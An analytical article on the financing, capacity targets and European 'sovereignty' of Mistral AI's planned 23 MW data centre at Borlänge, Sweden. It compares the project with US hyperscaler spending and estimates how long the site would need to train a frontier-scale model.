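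The size of the deal suggests Borlänge could be only part of it. By the earlier estimate, the site will cost Mistral about $270 million a year to run, including depreciation, or $1.35 billion over five years. If Microsoft rented all of it for five years at 25% above cost, it would pay about $1.7 billion, which is less than "multibillion" normally means. Mistral would also have no GPUs left there for its own models or other customers.

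France is therefore the only confirmed location. Microsoft may well use some GPUs in Sweden too, but neither company has announced this, so it would be unsafe to count Microsoft's billions as money for Borlänge.

### European Compute Units

Three weeks after the Microsoft deal, Mistral announced a way for smaller customers to buy capacity in advance. A European Compute Unit (ECU) gives its buyer several years of access to infrastructure that Mistral will build later. Buyers can use the units for different products, so they can rent GPUs at first and later switch to running models on Mistral's cloud.

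The first five buyers are ASML, the Spanish travel-technology company Amadeus, the French consultancy Capgemini, the French shipping group CMA CGM and Caisse des Dépôts, a French state financial institution. They have committed for around five years and cannot leave early, according to *Mistral pre-sells 1GW of compute it has not built yet* (Stanciuc, 2026), which cites an interview with Lacroix.

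That headline overstates the sale. Mistral hopes to build one gigawatt by 2030, and it has not published the price of a unit or the number it has sold. Five companies are very unlikely to have bought close to a gigawatt, which Mensch estimates would cost about $50 billion to build.

It is also unclear when the buyers pay. Stanciuc writes that they "commit money now", which could mean an advance payment or a binding promise to pay later. Mistral's own text mentions only "multi-year commitments".

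Even a customer's promise to pay helps Mistral borrow. GPUs lose value quickly, so a bank cannot rely on selling them if the borrower stops paying. The bank needs to know that the GPUs will earn enough, for long enough, to repay the loan. A five-year contract that customers cannot cancel covers most of the period over which companies usually write off servers, and large, established customers are likely to be able to pay throughout.

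If Mistral borrowed €600 million for five years at 8 per cent, it would repay about €150 million a year, including interest. The only public indication of what one of these customers might spend is a €100 million partnership that CMA CGM signed with Mistral in 2025. If all five customers committed that much over five years, they would together pay €100 million a year, two-thirds of the repayments. Banks usually want contracted income to exceed repayments by a comfortable margin, so Mistral would need more customers, larger orders or a smaller loan.

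Pooling the orders also matters because several companies that each need one or two megawatts can together justify a data centre that none of them could get built alone. Mistral says the combined demand will help determine where it builds, so the units could pay for capacity at Borlänge or somewhere else.

In return, the buyers take on risks that an ordinary cloud customer avoids. If Mistral builds late, they may have to find capacity elsewhere at short notice. If newer chips make computing much cheaper, they may have to keep paying the old price, unless their contracts allow for adjustment. The buyers benefit if GPUs stay scarce, since they will have reserved capacity that others cannot get.

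### Investors and lenders who are also customers

Orders from the ECU buyers are weaker evidence of open demand than they look, because some buyers have other reasons to support Mistral. ASML is Mistral's largest shareholder, and as Stanciuc notes, an order from an investor is less informative about the wider market than one from an outsider. The French state-owned Caisse des Dépôts owns about half of Bpifrance, which is both a Mistral shareholder and one of the seven lenders.

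Similar overlaps run through all five deals.

| Organisation | Shareholder | Lender | Customer | Supplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASML | yes | | yes | |
| Nvidia | yes | | probably | yes |
| Microsoft | yes | | yes | |
| BNP Paribas | yes | yes | yes | |
| Bpifrance | yes | yes | | |
| HSBC | | yes | yes | |

These companies may still need what they are buying, and companies often invest in suppliers they know well. BNP Paribas became Mistral's first customer in 2023, and its corporate and investment bank has given 65,000 users access to a platform for language models. CMA CGM's chairman, Rodolphe Saadé, says thousands of its employees already work with Mistral's technology.

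These overlapping roles could tie the companies' fortunes together. If Mistral ran into trouble, ASML could lose both money on its shares and computing capacity it had counted on, and BNP Paribas would be exposed in three ways. Amadeus's order is better evidence of demand, because the company is not among Mistral's known investors or lenders. Microsoft's order is too, because its stake is tiny compared with the billions it has committed. New ECU buyers with no other ties to Mistral would be stronger evidence still.

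### From about 50 MW today to 1 GW

Borlänge is part of Mistral's plan to have 200 MW of data-centre capacity by the end of 2027 and up to 1 GW by 2030. The company's known sites add up to much less than 200 MW.

| Site | Power | Status |
|---|---|---|
| Bruyères-le-Châtel, France | 44 MW | Running, at least in part |
| Les Ulis, France | 10 MW | Due in the third quarter of 2026 |
| Borlänge, Sweden | 23 MW | Due in 2027 |
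| Other sites | 123 MW | Locations not known |
| Target for the end of 2027 | 200 MW | |

Mistral plans to use the Les Ulis site, also south of Paris, for inference. The site is almost certainly the 10 MW cluster that the American operator Digital Realty is hosting on its Paris South campus, according to Datacentre Solutions' *Mistral AI leverages Digital Realty to expand its AI services across Europe*, so Mistral is a tenant there too.

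If Les Ulis opened on schedule and everything at Bruyères-le-Châtel is running, Mistral has 54 MW today. The number of GPUs is less certain. Nvidia says the first deployment has 18,000 "GB200 systems", and the loan pays for another 13,800 GB300s. At 72 GPUs and 120 kilowatts per rack, the two batches would draw about 53 MW, more than Mistral's total of 44 MW after the loan. Nvidia may have repeated the 18,000 from the original plan, or some of the machines may be at another site. If all 44 MW is at Bruyères-le-Châtel, the site can power at most about 12,600 GB200s alongside the GB300s.

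Borlänge will supply nearly an eighth of Mistral's 200 MW target. With about a year to go, more than 60 per cent of the target has no known location, and a data centre usually takes longer than a year to build. EcoDataCenter's third building at Borlänge is not due until early 2028, so a larger lease there would come too late. Mistral is also working with Bpifrance, Nvidia and the investment company MGX on Campus AI, a network of sites around a planned 1.4 GW campus in France, but Nvidia does not say when Mistral would get capacity from it.

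Mistral will probably miss its 200 MW target if the target refers to machines in operation. Linklaters calls it an ambition "to secure" 200 MW, which Mistral could meet by signing leases for buildings that open later. Mistral could also get closer to the target by renting space in data centres that others have nearly finished.

The 2030 goal would then require a fivefold increase in three years. That is hard to reconcile with Mensch's forecast, reported by Euronews, that Mistral's own computing capacity will grow by about 100 per cent over five years. This would take Mistral from 54 MW to 108 MW, about half of the 200 MW it wants by the end of 2027. He may have meant 100 per cent a year. Doubling every year from 54 MW would give about 860 MW at the end of 2030, close to the goal, but Mistral would not reach 200 MW until 2028.

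Money is an even greater obstacle. A gigawatt at Mensch's price would cost about €42 billion, nearly eight times what Mistral has raised from the two share sales and the loan, and some of the money raised has to pay for research and staff. At Mistral's present valuation, shareholders could not provide the rest without taking a large part of the company. Most of it would have to come from lenders, from partners who pay for buildings and hardware, or from customers who pay early. Mistral could also sell shares on the stock market, but Bergqvist said in September that it was not in talks about doing so.

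### Paying for Borlänge itself

Borlänge is small enough that Mistral could pay for it with the money it already has, but it will more likely borrow for part of the hardware, as it did in France, and keep its cash for research and other sites. The European Investment Bank, the EU's bank, is one possible lender. Its €3 billion Mistral project covers France and Sweden, and a loan for that project would be the first known borrowing to include Borlänge.

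If lenders covered 70 per cent of the upper hardware estimate, they would provide about €610 million. Mistral would pay the other €260 million, less than a tenth of what it raised in September 2026. Rent and electricity would cost about €50 million a year, on top of the loan repayments.

The first GB300s arrived three months before Mistral announced the French loan, so either Mistral or its suppliers had to cover the cost in the meantime. With €3 billion of new money, Mistral can also take delivery of its racks at Borlänge before a loan is in place.

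## How European the project is, layer by layer

EcoDataCenter and Mistral can offer a service that Europeans run, with customers' data in Europe and mostly out of reach of American courts. In their press release, they aim for an AI stack that is European "across the entire AI value chain", but that is impossible while the stack runs on Nvidia's chips.

### Four meanings of sovereignty

People use "digital sovereignty" for several different things. Four of them matter at Borlänge:

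- *Location.* The provider stores and processes data in Europe.
- *Law.* Only European authorities can order the provider to hand the data over.
- *Continuity.* No foreign government or company can stop the service.
- *Technology.* Europeans own the chips, software and models behind the service.

A service can meet some of these conditions and fail others. Microsoft has data centres in Gävle, about 100 km east of Borlänge. Customers' data there can stay in Sweden, but Microsoft has to obey American courts. If a hospital runs a downloaded Chinese model on its own servers, none of the technology is European, but the model's developer cannot stop it or demand the hospital's data.

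Continuity of service has become a bigger worry in the past two years. In May 2025 the Associated Press reported that the chief prosecutor of the International Criminal Court had lost his Microsoft email account after the United States imposed sanctions on him. Microsoft said it had never stopped serving the court. A year later, Mensch told a French parliamentary inquiry under oath that users of AI in essential services must make sure nobody can cut off their access, and that this was not a theoretical question (Assemblée nationale, *Compte rendu n° 42*, 2026).

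### The European Commission's yardstick

The European Commission's *Cloud Sovereignty Framework* (2025) turns these ideas into a test for companies that want to sell cloud services to EU institutions. It has five levels, called SEALs (Sovereignty Effectiveness Assurance Levels).

| Level | Name | What it means |
|---|---|---|
| SEAL-0 | No sovereignty | Non-EU companies have exclusive control, under non-EU law |
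| SEAL-1 | Jurisdictional sovereignty | EU law applies on paper but is hard to enforce |
| SEAL-2 | Data sovereignty | EU law is enforceable, but important non-EU dependencies remain |
| SEAL-3 | Digital resilience | Non-EU companies have only marginal control |
| SEAL-4 | Full digital sovereignty | The EU has complete control, with no critical non-EU dependencies |

A bidder receives a level for each of eight objectives, such as legal protection, operations and supply chain. The buyer sets a minimum level for each objective and rejects any bid that misses one. Bids that pass also receive an overall score, in which supply chain counts for 20 per cent, more than any other objective. Technology, operations and strategic control count for 15 per cent each.

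The European Commission used the test for a €180 million contract it awarded to four cloud providers in April 2026. According to its *Sovereign Cloud Framework explained* (2026), the overall score is based on 48 criteria.

Nobody has published such an assessment of Borlänge, but the weights allow a rough estimate. Mistral would lose points for Nvidia's role mainly under supply chain and technology, which together make up 35 per cent of the score. With half marks on those two and full marks on everything else, Mistral would score 82.5 per cent. With no marks on either, it could still reach 65 per cent. Full marks elsewhere is a generous assumption, but the Swedish cloud company Safespring gave itself a similar score, 86.25 per cent, and blamed non-EU hardware for part of the shortfall, according to European Cloud (2026).

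The levels are harder to satisfy, because a provider cannot make up for American chips with Swedish electricity. Borlänge could not reach SEAL-4 for its supply chain, since Nvidia is a critical dependency, but SEAL-2 looks realistic.

### Who controls each layer

| Layer | Who controls it | If a foreign supplier or government withdrew |
|---|---|---|
| Electricity | Swedish grid companies, Nordic producers | Little effect |
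| Land and building | EcoDataCenter | Little immediate effect |
| Operation | EcoDataCenter and Mistral | Little effect |
| Chips | Nvidia, with factories in Taiwan | Installed machines would run, without replacements |
| Network and system software | Largely Nvidia | Installed versions would run, without updates |
| Models | Mistral | Little effect |
| Shareholders | Founders, European and foreign investors | New money would be harder to raise |
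| Customers | Mostly European companies, plus Microsoft | Mistral would lose revenue |

*Electricity* is the most European layer but accounts for little of the cost. Mensch told the inquiry that electricity makes up about 10 per cent of the cost of an AI service, so if Europe supplied only the power, 90 per cent of the value would go to others. At Borlänge the share is probably lower, at about 7 per cent (€16 million of Mistral's estimated €225 million in yearly costs).

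*The building* belongs to EcoDataCenter, a Swedish company with a Swedish majority owner and mostly European lenders. An American buyer could take over the company but would normally have to honour Mistral's lease. Sweden can also block foreign takeovers of sensitive businesses under a law in force since December 2023.

*Operation* is split between the two companies. Mistral runs the computers itself, so EcoDataCenter needs no access to customers' data, though it could shut the computers down by cutting their power. A European court could settle a dispute between them over this.

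*The chips* are the least European layer. Nvidia designs them in California, the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them, and much of their memory comes from South Korea. No European company sells a comparable GPU, and the nearest alternative, AMD, is also American. If Nvidia or the US government stopped a delivery, Mistral would still be paying rent for the hall meant to house those chips.

A ban after delivery would do slower damage. Mistral does not need Nvidia's permission to run the GPUs from day to day, and Nvidia said in August 2025 that its chips contain no kill switches. But some GPUs would fail each year. If 5 per cent failed annually and Mistral could get no spares, the number working at Borlänge would fall from an estimated 7,400 to about 5,700 after five years. Rivals with newer chips would probably hurt Mistral before these failures did.

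A war or blockade around Taiwan would be different, since it would cut off American companies too. Machines already running in Sweden would then become more valuable.

*The network and system software* also depend heavily on Nvidia, which makes the links inside each rack and CUDA, the software through which AI programs use the GPUs. Mistral has not named the supplier of the network between the racks. If Nvidia withdrew, the installed software would keep working, but Mistral would gradually run into security holes that it could not fix itself. The layers above are less of a problem, because much cloud software is open source. Mensch said that building the rest of a cloud is largely a matter of knowing how to run such software.

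*Mistral's models* are the clearest European success in the stack. The company owns them and, according to Mensch, is training the new generation in France. Customers who have downloaded the open models can keep using them even if Mistral disappears.

Mistral also hosts open models from other developers. Customers can use these models in Europe and keep using them, since a developer cannot remotely disable a copy on Mistral's servers. But the developer still decides how the model behaves and whether the next version will be open. Mensch similarly warned the inquiry that Europeans who import models depend on choices and biases from the United States and China.

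*The shareholders* come from several continents. Mensch said that venture capital firms held less than 30 per cent of Mistral in May 2026, and that part of their profit would go to the United States. French Tech Journal's *Mistral AI CEO Mensch to French Lawmakers* applies the figure to all foreign capital, a broader claim than the one in the official record. Nvidia, Microsoft, Samsung and BlackRock funds also own shares.

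Foreign investors could influence Mistral's direction if they gained enough votes, but they could not shut down a data centre by selling their shares. Mistral does not publish how its voting rights are divided.

*The customers* are mostly European. Mensch put Europe's share of sales at 60 per cent in February and 75 per cent in May, including 30 per cent from France. Since August, customers have been able to choose whether Mistral runs their requests in Europe or the United States, The Next Web reported.

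### Which governments can demand the data

The CLOUD Act is the American law that European buyers mention most often. It grew out of a case in which American investigators had a warrant for emails on a Microsoft server in Ireland. In 2016 an appeals court ruled that the existing law did not cover data abroad. Congress changed that in March 2018 by passing the CLOUD Act, which requires a provider under US jurisdiction to hand over data in its "possession, custody, or control", wherever the servers are.

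To get the content of messages, investigators must convince a judge that a crime has probably taken place and that a particular account contains evidence of it. The provider can challenge the order. The legal scholars Swire and Daskal point out that the Act covers only criminal investigations, while intelligence agencies work under other laws.

The U.S. Department of Justice's *Promoting Public Safety, Privacy, and the Rule of Law Around the World* (2019) lists France among the countries that, like the United States, can compel companies to produce data from abroad.

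At a French Senate hearing on 10 June 2025, senators asked Anton Carniaux, Microsoft France's legal director, whether he could guarantee that French citizens' data would never go to the American authorities without French approval. PPC Land's *Microsoft can't protect French data from US government access* reports that he said under oath that he could not. ActuIA's *Sensitive data and Cloud Act* reports that Microsoft's managers also said no European company or public body had been affected so far. Microsoft promises in its contracts to keep data in the EU, but that promise does not override an American court order.

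Mistral is less exposed to American jurisdiction because it is a French company with no American parent that could access its servers, but it is not immune. Swire and Daskal say American courts have no power over a European company that operates only outside the United States, but Mistral has American customers and, according to the press release, a strong presence there. The Department of Justice says jurisdiction over a foreign company depends on the facts of each case and becomes more likely the more business the company directs at the United States.

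Even then, investigators would have to show that the company they ordered to produce the data controlled it. Mistral could strengthen its position by denying its American staff access to European customers' data. Customers can also hold their own encryption keys, which protects stored documents. This helps less with a live request, because a model has to read the text to answer it.

The route a customer takes to Mistral's models therefore matters as much as the location of the servers.

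| Where the customer runs the model | Who controls the data | Exposure to American court orders |
|---|---|---|
| Its own servers | The customer | Only through its own American business |
| Mistral's European servers | Mistral | Some, through Mistral's American business |
| Microsoft's cloud | Microsoft | Full |
| A disconnected Microsoft system on its own site | The customer | Low while it stays disconnected |

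The disconnected option uses Azure Local, a Microsoft product that can run without an internet connection, according to IO+'s *Microsoft and Mistral deepen ties for European AI sovereignty* (2026). If Microsoft uses some of Mistral's GPUs at Borlänge for its own cloud customers, those customers' data would be in the same halls as Mistral's customers' data but would be subject to Microsoft's legal exposure.

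### American export controls

American law reaches much further into the project through export controls on its machines than through the CLOUD Act, which concerns data. The United States claims authority over advanced chips that contain or depend on American technology, even when a Taiwanese factory makes them and a French company buys them. Sellers need a licence to ship these chips to certain countries.

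The United States has treated France and Sweden favourably so far. In January 2025 the Biden administration issued a rule that divided countries into three groups for chip exports. France and Sweden were among 18 allies in the top group, which could buy chips almost freely, while Poland and several other EU members faced limits. The Trump administration withdrew the rule in May 2025, before its main limits took effect.

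The next big change came in November 2026, when the United States also began requiring licences for advanced chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Brazil and Thailand, because it fears that buyers there will pass them on to China (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). Neither France nor Sweden is among the five, so the new requirement should not delay Mistral's racks.

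Another part of the rule, which could affect Mistral directly, requires a licence for chips in data centres that provide "significant" computing power to companies with headquarters or a parent company in China or another country under an American arms embargo. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) says the aim is to stop buyers getting around the controls by renting chips in third countries. Euronews' *US clamps down on chip 'loophole' in foreign access to advanced chips* (2026) calls such access a loophole.

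Mistral will therefore have to check who its large customers are and who owns them. If a Chinese carmaker's European subsidiary wanted to rent a big share of the Borlänge data centre, Mistral might need permission from the US government, even though the seller, the building and the user were all in Europe. Few of Mistral's known customers are likely to be affected, but more could be as the company grows in Asia.

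The rules can also change quickly. The government filed this one on 16 November, and it took effect three days later. Mistral expects to receive its machines in 2027 and to keep buying until at least 2030, so it is relying on France and Sweden remaining in favour for years.

### The case for calling it European

Supporters of the project rarely argue that Europe can do without American chips. Mensch told the inquiry that Europe "obviously" cannot compete in AI without outside suppliers. He asked the deputies to think of sovereignty as bargaining power rather than isolation. He argued that Europe can bargain if it makes some of its digital services and exports a few, but not if it imports them all.

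Nvidia also depends on Europe, because TSMC needs machines from the Dutch company ASML to make the most advanced chips. This protects Europe less than it seems to, because withholding the machines would reduce the supply of chips to European buyers too. ASML also uses American components, which gives Washington influence over what it can sell.

The practical argument is stronger. Borlänge offers a real improvement over an American cloud for banks, public agencies and manufacturers, which mostly need to know where their data is, who can demand it and whether the service will still be there next year. Since January 2025, EU rules have required banks to prepare ways of leaving their critical technology suppliers. An American chip in a French company's server does not let the US government read a bank's files, and the server would keep working through a trade dispute.

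Access to American models is also becoming less predictable. *Fable 5 & Mythos 5*, from the French advisory body Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, describes an American executive order of 2 June 2026 that asks AI companies to give the government 30 days of access to new models before release. It also notes that Anthropic has given a few companies early access to its latest models. European firms outside such a group have to wait, but they can fall back on a domestic supplier, even if its models are less capable.

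Mensch's other argument is economic. He says a gigawatt of AI capacity costs about $10 billion a year over five years and can bring in $20 billion a year. If racks make up 69 per cent of the cost, as Foxconn estimates, about a third of the revenue goes to Nvidia and other hardware suppliers. The operator keeps half to spend on research and staff. On these numbers, buying American chips and selling European services keeps much more money in Europe than buying the services from an American cloud company. But the calculation depends on high sales, and Mensch was describing a much larger operation than Mistral's.

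### The case against

Critics worry that dependence on Nvidia, American investors and Microsoft could return control to those Mistral says it is freeing Europe from. Arnaud Saint-Martin, a deputy from the left-wing party La France insoumise, raised this concern at the May hearing, asking how digital sovereignty fitted with Campus AI, the planned French campus in which Nvidia and the Abu Dhabi investment company MGX are partners.

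Mensch replied that Mistral's role in Campus AI was very small and that no European investor could put up tens of billions of euros. France lacks the large pension funds that finance such projects elsewhere. He said foreign money was acceptable if the governance was good and Europeans kept control, and he called sovereignty a path that starts from the economy as it is. This is a reasonable answer on financing, but it also lets Mistral describe almost any dependence as temporary. The company has published no date or plan for replacing Nvidia.

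Cyrielle Chatelain, the Green deputy who wrote the inquiry's report, asked whether Americans could buy Mistral. Mensch said the company turns down such approaches and plans to list on the stock market eventually. In his view, a founder who sells has in a way failed. French law also lets the government block a non-European takeover of a company in a sensitive technology such as AI. Neither Mensch's intentions nor the law would protect Mistral from running short of money and having to accept difficult terms from a large supplier or customer.

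Microsoft could become that customer. In May, Chatelain asked Mensch about the risk that non-European companies would fill Europe's new data centres and take their electricity. Mensch shared the concern and said that once American companies had taken the available power, Europeans would have nothing left to work with. In July, he agreed to let Microsoft use part of Mistral's European capacity.

Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, says the partnership gives Europeans the best AI "without compromising control over their data, operations or digital future". IO+ argues that it shows European AI firms can use American money and sales networks without giving up their independence. The deal leaves Mistral in charge of the machines, and Microsoft's payments could help it build more. But Mistral's researchers and European customers cannot use the GPUs that Microsoft rents while the contract lasts.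 If Microsoft came to provide much of Mistral's revenue, it would also have a strong position when negotiating a renewal.

The objection about Nvidia is the most serious of the three for Borlänge itself, because Mistral has no alternative supplier. American investors matter less as long as they lack control. Microsoft's influence depends on how much of the capacity it takes.

### Public buyers and EU rules

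Mensch had already argued in Stockholm against state-owned AI, and in May he told the deputies that governments should help mainly by buying. He asked for large, concentrated orders instead of scattered subsidies. He said a government may decide where to spend its money but should not tell the supplier how to use it.

He also warned that unless France combines its strength in AI with its spare electricity, "we will become a vassal state", as translated in Paperjam's *Luxembourg held up as an example by Arthur Mensch*. He said Europe has about two years before American companies take the available power. The warning serves Mistral, which would benefit from the orders he was asking for, but the inquiry reached a similar conclusion about France's position. After 45 hearings, it adopted a report in July 2026 that portrays the country as "vassalised" by American technology companies, according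 to Theatrum Belli's *Dépendances numériques*.

Borlänge is a private project. Public customers account for only about 20 per cent of Mistral's software sales, though public institutions are among its investors.

Mistral wants EU law to favour suppliers like itself. Its policy paper, *European AI: A playbook to own it*, proposes a preference in strategic public contracts for "European-controlled" companies, meaning those that have their seat in the EU, do a substantial part of their work there and are free of decisive foreign control. For computing infrastructure, the paper adds conditions on data location, EU jurisdiction, voting rights and energy use. Borlänge should meet the energy condition easily, because the proposal allows energy overheads of up to 30 per cent and a modern liquid-cooled hall needs about half that.

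None of these conditions covers where the chips come from. This suits Mistral, although a rule against American chips would also exclude almost every other AI cloud in Europe. Audrey Herblin-Stoop, Mistral's head of public affairs, set a stricter legal standard, telling the inquiry that data in a sovereign cloud should never come under American jurisdiction. Mistral may not be able to guarantee that itself, because it does business in the United States.

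The EU has not settled on one definition of sovereignty. The Executive Brief's *EU launches sovereignty package with auditable UAL cloud rules* describes new cloud levels called UALs, alongside a second Chips Act to strengthen Europe's semiconductor industry. The UALs add to the SEALs, to a German set of criteria, and to SecNumCloud, the French certification for sensitive government data.

The choice of rules could matter to Mistral because SecNumCloud limits non-EU shareholders to 24 per cent each and 39 per cent together. Unless the venture capital firms bought new shares, the September share sale reduced their holding from just under 30 per cent to about 26 per cent. Samsung was in talks to invest up to €1 billion, which would add almost 5 points. If all the venture capital firms are from outside the EU, about 8 points would remain under the combined limit for Nvidia, Microsoft, BlackRock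 and other non-EU shareholders, so another large foreign investment could put Mistral over it.

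## The project beside US spending on AI infrastructure

Amazon, Alphabet, Microsoft and Meta expect combined capital expenditure of $720–740 billion in 2026. The €1.2 billion for Borlänge is about $1.43 billion at the announcement-day rate of $1.19 to the euro, so the four companies plan to spend roughly 500 times as much in one year. But the two sums cover different periods and include different kinds of spending.

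### What the totals include

The American plans cover a single year, while the €1.2 billion covers an unknown number of years. If it were spread evenly over five years, it would come to $286 million a year, and the ratio of planned American spending to Mistral's would rise from 500 to more than 2,500.

Other differences make the gap smaller. Amazon's total includes the warehouses and delivery network of its online shop, as GeekWire points out. Amazon also named robotics and satellites among the reasons for its 2026 spending plan when it announced the plan in February. In *Follow the CAPEX*, Fitzgerald (2026) puts third-quarter spending by AWS, Amazon's cloud division, at $51.1 billion of the company's $78.7 billion. That is 65 per cent, although Fitzgerald's text gives 73. Some of the AWS money also pays for ordinary cloud computing rather than AI.

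The Swedish figure probably isn't all capital expenditure either. If it includes years of rent and electricity, the fairest figure to compare with the American plans is the estimated €740–870 million for the machines.

"US spending" is also imprecise, because the four companies build data centres all over the world, including in Sweden, and rent much of the capacity to others. Herrera (2026) reports in *Amazon shares sink as spending on AI overshadows growth in cloud unit* that Anthropic alone has promised to spend at least $389.9 billion on computing from Microsoft, Alphabet, Amazon and other suppliers.

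### How many days of spending equal €1.2 billion

The calculation divides the $1.43 billion for Borlänge by each company's average daily spending. Amazon's current plan of $220 billion averages $603 million a day, so the Borlänge investment equals 2.4 days of Amazon's spending. Where a company gave a range, the table uses the midpoint.

| Company | Plan in early 2026 | Days | Plan in October 2026 | Days |
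|---|---|---|---|---|
| Amazon | $200 billion | 2.6 | $220 billion | 2.4 |
| Alphabet | $175–185 billion | 2.9 | $195–205 billion | 2.6 |
| Microsoft | $140 billion or more (estimate) | 3.7 | $170 billion | 3.1 |
| Meta | $115–135 billion | 4.2 | $135–145 billion | 3.7 |
| All four | $640 billion or more | 0.8 | $720–740 billion | 0.7 |

The early plans for Alphabet and Meta come from Alphabet's *2025 Q4 Earnings Call* and from Meta, which includes some lease payments in its total. Microsoft's early figure is Fitzgerald's own estimate. Microsoft had spent $37.5 billion in its latest quarter at the time, or $150 billion a year at that rate. Using that figure instead would lower the result to 3.5 days.

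Between the two sets of plans, the four companies added about $85 billion, some 60 times the Borlänge investment. Only Microsoft has since lowered its plans slightly, taking $5 billion off its July forecast because outside suppliers were late in delivering capacity. Mistral runs the same risk with EcoDataCenter. *Microsoft’s cloud growth accelerates, and so too does the spending* (Herrera, 2026) reports that demand still exceeded supply, according to Microsoft's chief financial officer, Amy Hood.

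Fitzgerald thinks the four companies could spend a trillion dollars in 2027. At that rate, they would be spending the equivalent of €1.2 billion about every half a day by the time Borlänge opens.

Alphabet's accounts allow a closer comparison because they break down its spending on technical infrastructure. In the third quarter, about 65 per cent of that spending, or roughly $33 billion, went on servers and networking equipment, and the rest went on data centres. At the upper estimate, all the machines for Borlänge would cost about $1.04 billion. At its third-quarter rate, Alphabet spends that much on servers and networking equipment in less than three days.

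Anthropic is a closer counterpart to Mistral than these four companies, which get most of their cash from cloud businesses, advertising networks or shops. Mistral is mainly a model developer that has started buying its own machines. Anthropic has committed to spending at least $110 billion on Amazon's cloud between May 2026 and April 2036, an average of $11 billion a year. A cloud bill covers machines, buildings, electricity and the seller's profit, so it resembles the "hardware plus rent" reading of the €1.2 billion. At that average rate, Anthropic would spend the equivalent of the Borlänge sum with Amazon alone in about 47 days.

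Spending on this scale has become a strain even for the largest companies. The four companies' combined free cash flow, the cash left after running costs and investment, fell by 70 per cent in a year to $62 billion. Amazon's was minus $42.4 billion over the past twelve months, and its shares dropped when it reported this. A cutback by these companies would help Mistral get GPUs sooner and perhaps more cheaply. It would also lower the price of rented computing, which would hurt Mistral if it had already bought its racks at 2027 prices.

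### Power and chips at three American campuses

Spending is a poor guide to how much computing a company can do, because prices vary and spending totals don't show how much has been built. Three US sites had large amounts of AI capacity running by the end of 2025.

Elon Musk's AI company xAI, now part of SpaceX, built Colossus in an old appliance factory in Memphis, Tennessee. Musk said in July 2025 that it was running 230,000 GPUs, of which 30,000 were from Nvidia's GB200 generation and the rest were older. It had about 300 MW of power.

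Abilene, in Texas, is the first campus of Stargate, OpenAI's data-centre programme. The developer Crusoe opened the first two of eight planned buildings in September 2025. Together, they have more than 200 MW of capacity and room for up to 100,000 Nvidia GB200 chips. The full campus is planned to have 1.2 GW.

Project Rainier is a group of Amazon data centres for Anthropic, the largest of them at New Carlisle, Indiana. In October 2025 Amazon said nearly 500,000 of its Trainium2 chips were in use. It plans 2.2 GW of capacity at New Carlisle.

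| Site | Power | AI chips | As of |
|---|---|---|---|
| Borlänge, Mistral's share | 23 MW | about 7,400 (estimate) | 2027 |
| Colossus | about 300 MW | 230,000 | July 2025 |
| Abilene, first two buildings | over 200 MW | up to 100,000 | September 2025 |
| Project Rainier | 2.2 GW planned at New Carlisle | nearly 500,000 | October 2025 |

Colossus had about 13 times the power of Mistral's share of Borlänge two years before Borlänge is due to open. The full Abilene campus would have 52 times the power of Mistral's share. Mistral's target of 1 GW across all its European sites by 2030 is below the planned power of Abilene alone and less than half that of New Carlisle. The three campuses were still growing at the end of 2025, so the gap is probably wider now.

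The chip counts make the gap look larger than it is. In the 8-bit number format FP8, one Rubin GPU has a peak speed of 17.5 petaflops, compared with about two for the H100, the Nvidia chip that made up most of Colossus. Mistral's 7,400 GPUs would therefore match about 65,000 H100s, or nearly a quarter of the computing power running at Colossus in July 2025 and about a fifth of Project Rainier's. Rubin improved much less in the older 16-bit format, BF16, where the shares fall to about 11 and 9 per cent.

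Borlänge should get much more computing out of each megawatt than the older American sites because it will open later, with newer Rubin chips. This advantage won't last, since American campuses that open in 2027 will also use Rubin chips or newer ones. Between Borlänge and those campuses, the gap in computing will be roughly proportional to the gap in megawatts.

### How long 10²⁶ operations would take

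A more useful way to judge 23 MW is by what Mistral could train with it. Developers measure the size of a training run in arithmetic operations. Until recently, outsiders had to guess how many the leading American models took.

Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's co-founder and chief science officer, reports in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026) that most Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10²⁶ operations to train, including some that advanced the state of the art. Another co-founder, Sam McCandlish, said that some of the models used far less and that outsiders had generally overestimated the computing behind Claude, according to 凤凰网's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026). The limit covers the later stages of training as well as the first, according to a discussion on the forum LessWrong (backslashN's *backslashN's Shortform*, 2026).

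The time Borlänge would need is 10²⁶ divided by the product of the number of GPUs, the peak speed of each, and utilisation, which is the share of that peak they reach in practice. Utilisation is always well below 100 per cent, because GPUs wait for data from memory and from each other, and some fail. For a large run, 40 per cent is good and 25 per cent is mediocre. The estimates below assume that all 7,400 GPUs work on the run day and night.

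| Number format | Peak speed of each GPU | Time at 40% utilisation | Time at 25% utilisation |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 (16 bits) | 4 petaflops | 98 days | 156 days |
| FP8 (8 bits) | 17.5 petaflops | 22 days | 36 days |
| NVFP4 (4 bits) | 35 petaflops | 11 days | 18 days |

The FP8 row is the most realistic for 2027. Developers have already trained large models in that format, while training mostly in 4 bits is newer and riskier. Utilisation also tends to fall as the format gets smaller, because arithmetic speeds up more than data movement. About a month is a reasonable estimate, or nearer six weeks with the lowest GPU count estimated, 5,900.

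A month is short for a site so much smaller than Abilene. At the earlier estimate of €3.50 per GPU-hour, a run of 10²⁶ operations would cost Mistral between €14 million and €22 million in FP8. Even the slowest case in the table would cost less than €100 million.

Training would take longer under Mensch's plan to serve customers by day and train at night. With eight hours of training a night, the same FP8 run would take 67 to 107 days. In BF16 at 40 per cent utilisation, it would take most of a year.

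Borlänge might need much longer than a month to produce a model as good as Claude, because "most" leaves out some models, which may include the strongest. In the LessWrong discussion, Vladimir Nesov guesses that Anthropic's Fable 5.0 needed about 3 × 10²⁶ operations in BF16, and that the company's next and larger model might need 15 × 10²⁶. At 40 per cent utilisation, Borlänge would need nearly ten months to train the first and four years to train the second. Nesov is an outsider who lowered earlier guesses after Anthropic's disclosure.

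The other reason is that the same number of operations produces better models at some companies than at others. McCandlish believes Anthropic trains more efficiently than its competitors, and attributes much of the recent progress to better algorithms. A developer without those methods could use 10²⁶ operations and get a weaker model.

### Why one training run is a small part of the demand

Anthropic has promised to spend $389.9 billion on computing over up to ten years, more than 3,000 times the cost of the slowest run in the table. If a run of 10²⁶ operations costs less than €100 million, the size of that commitment needs explaining.

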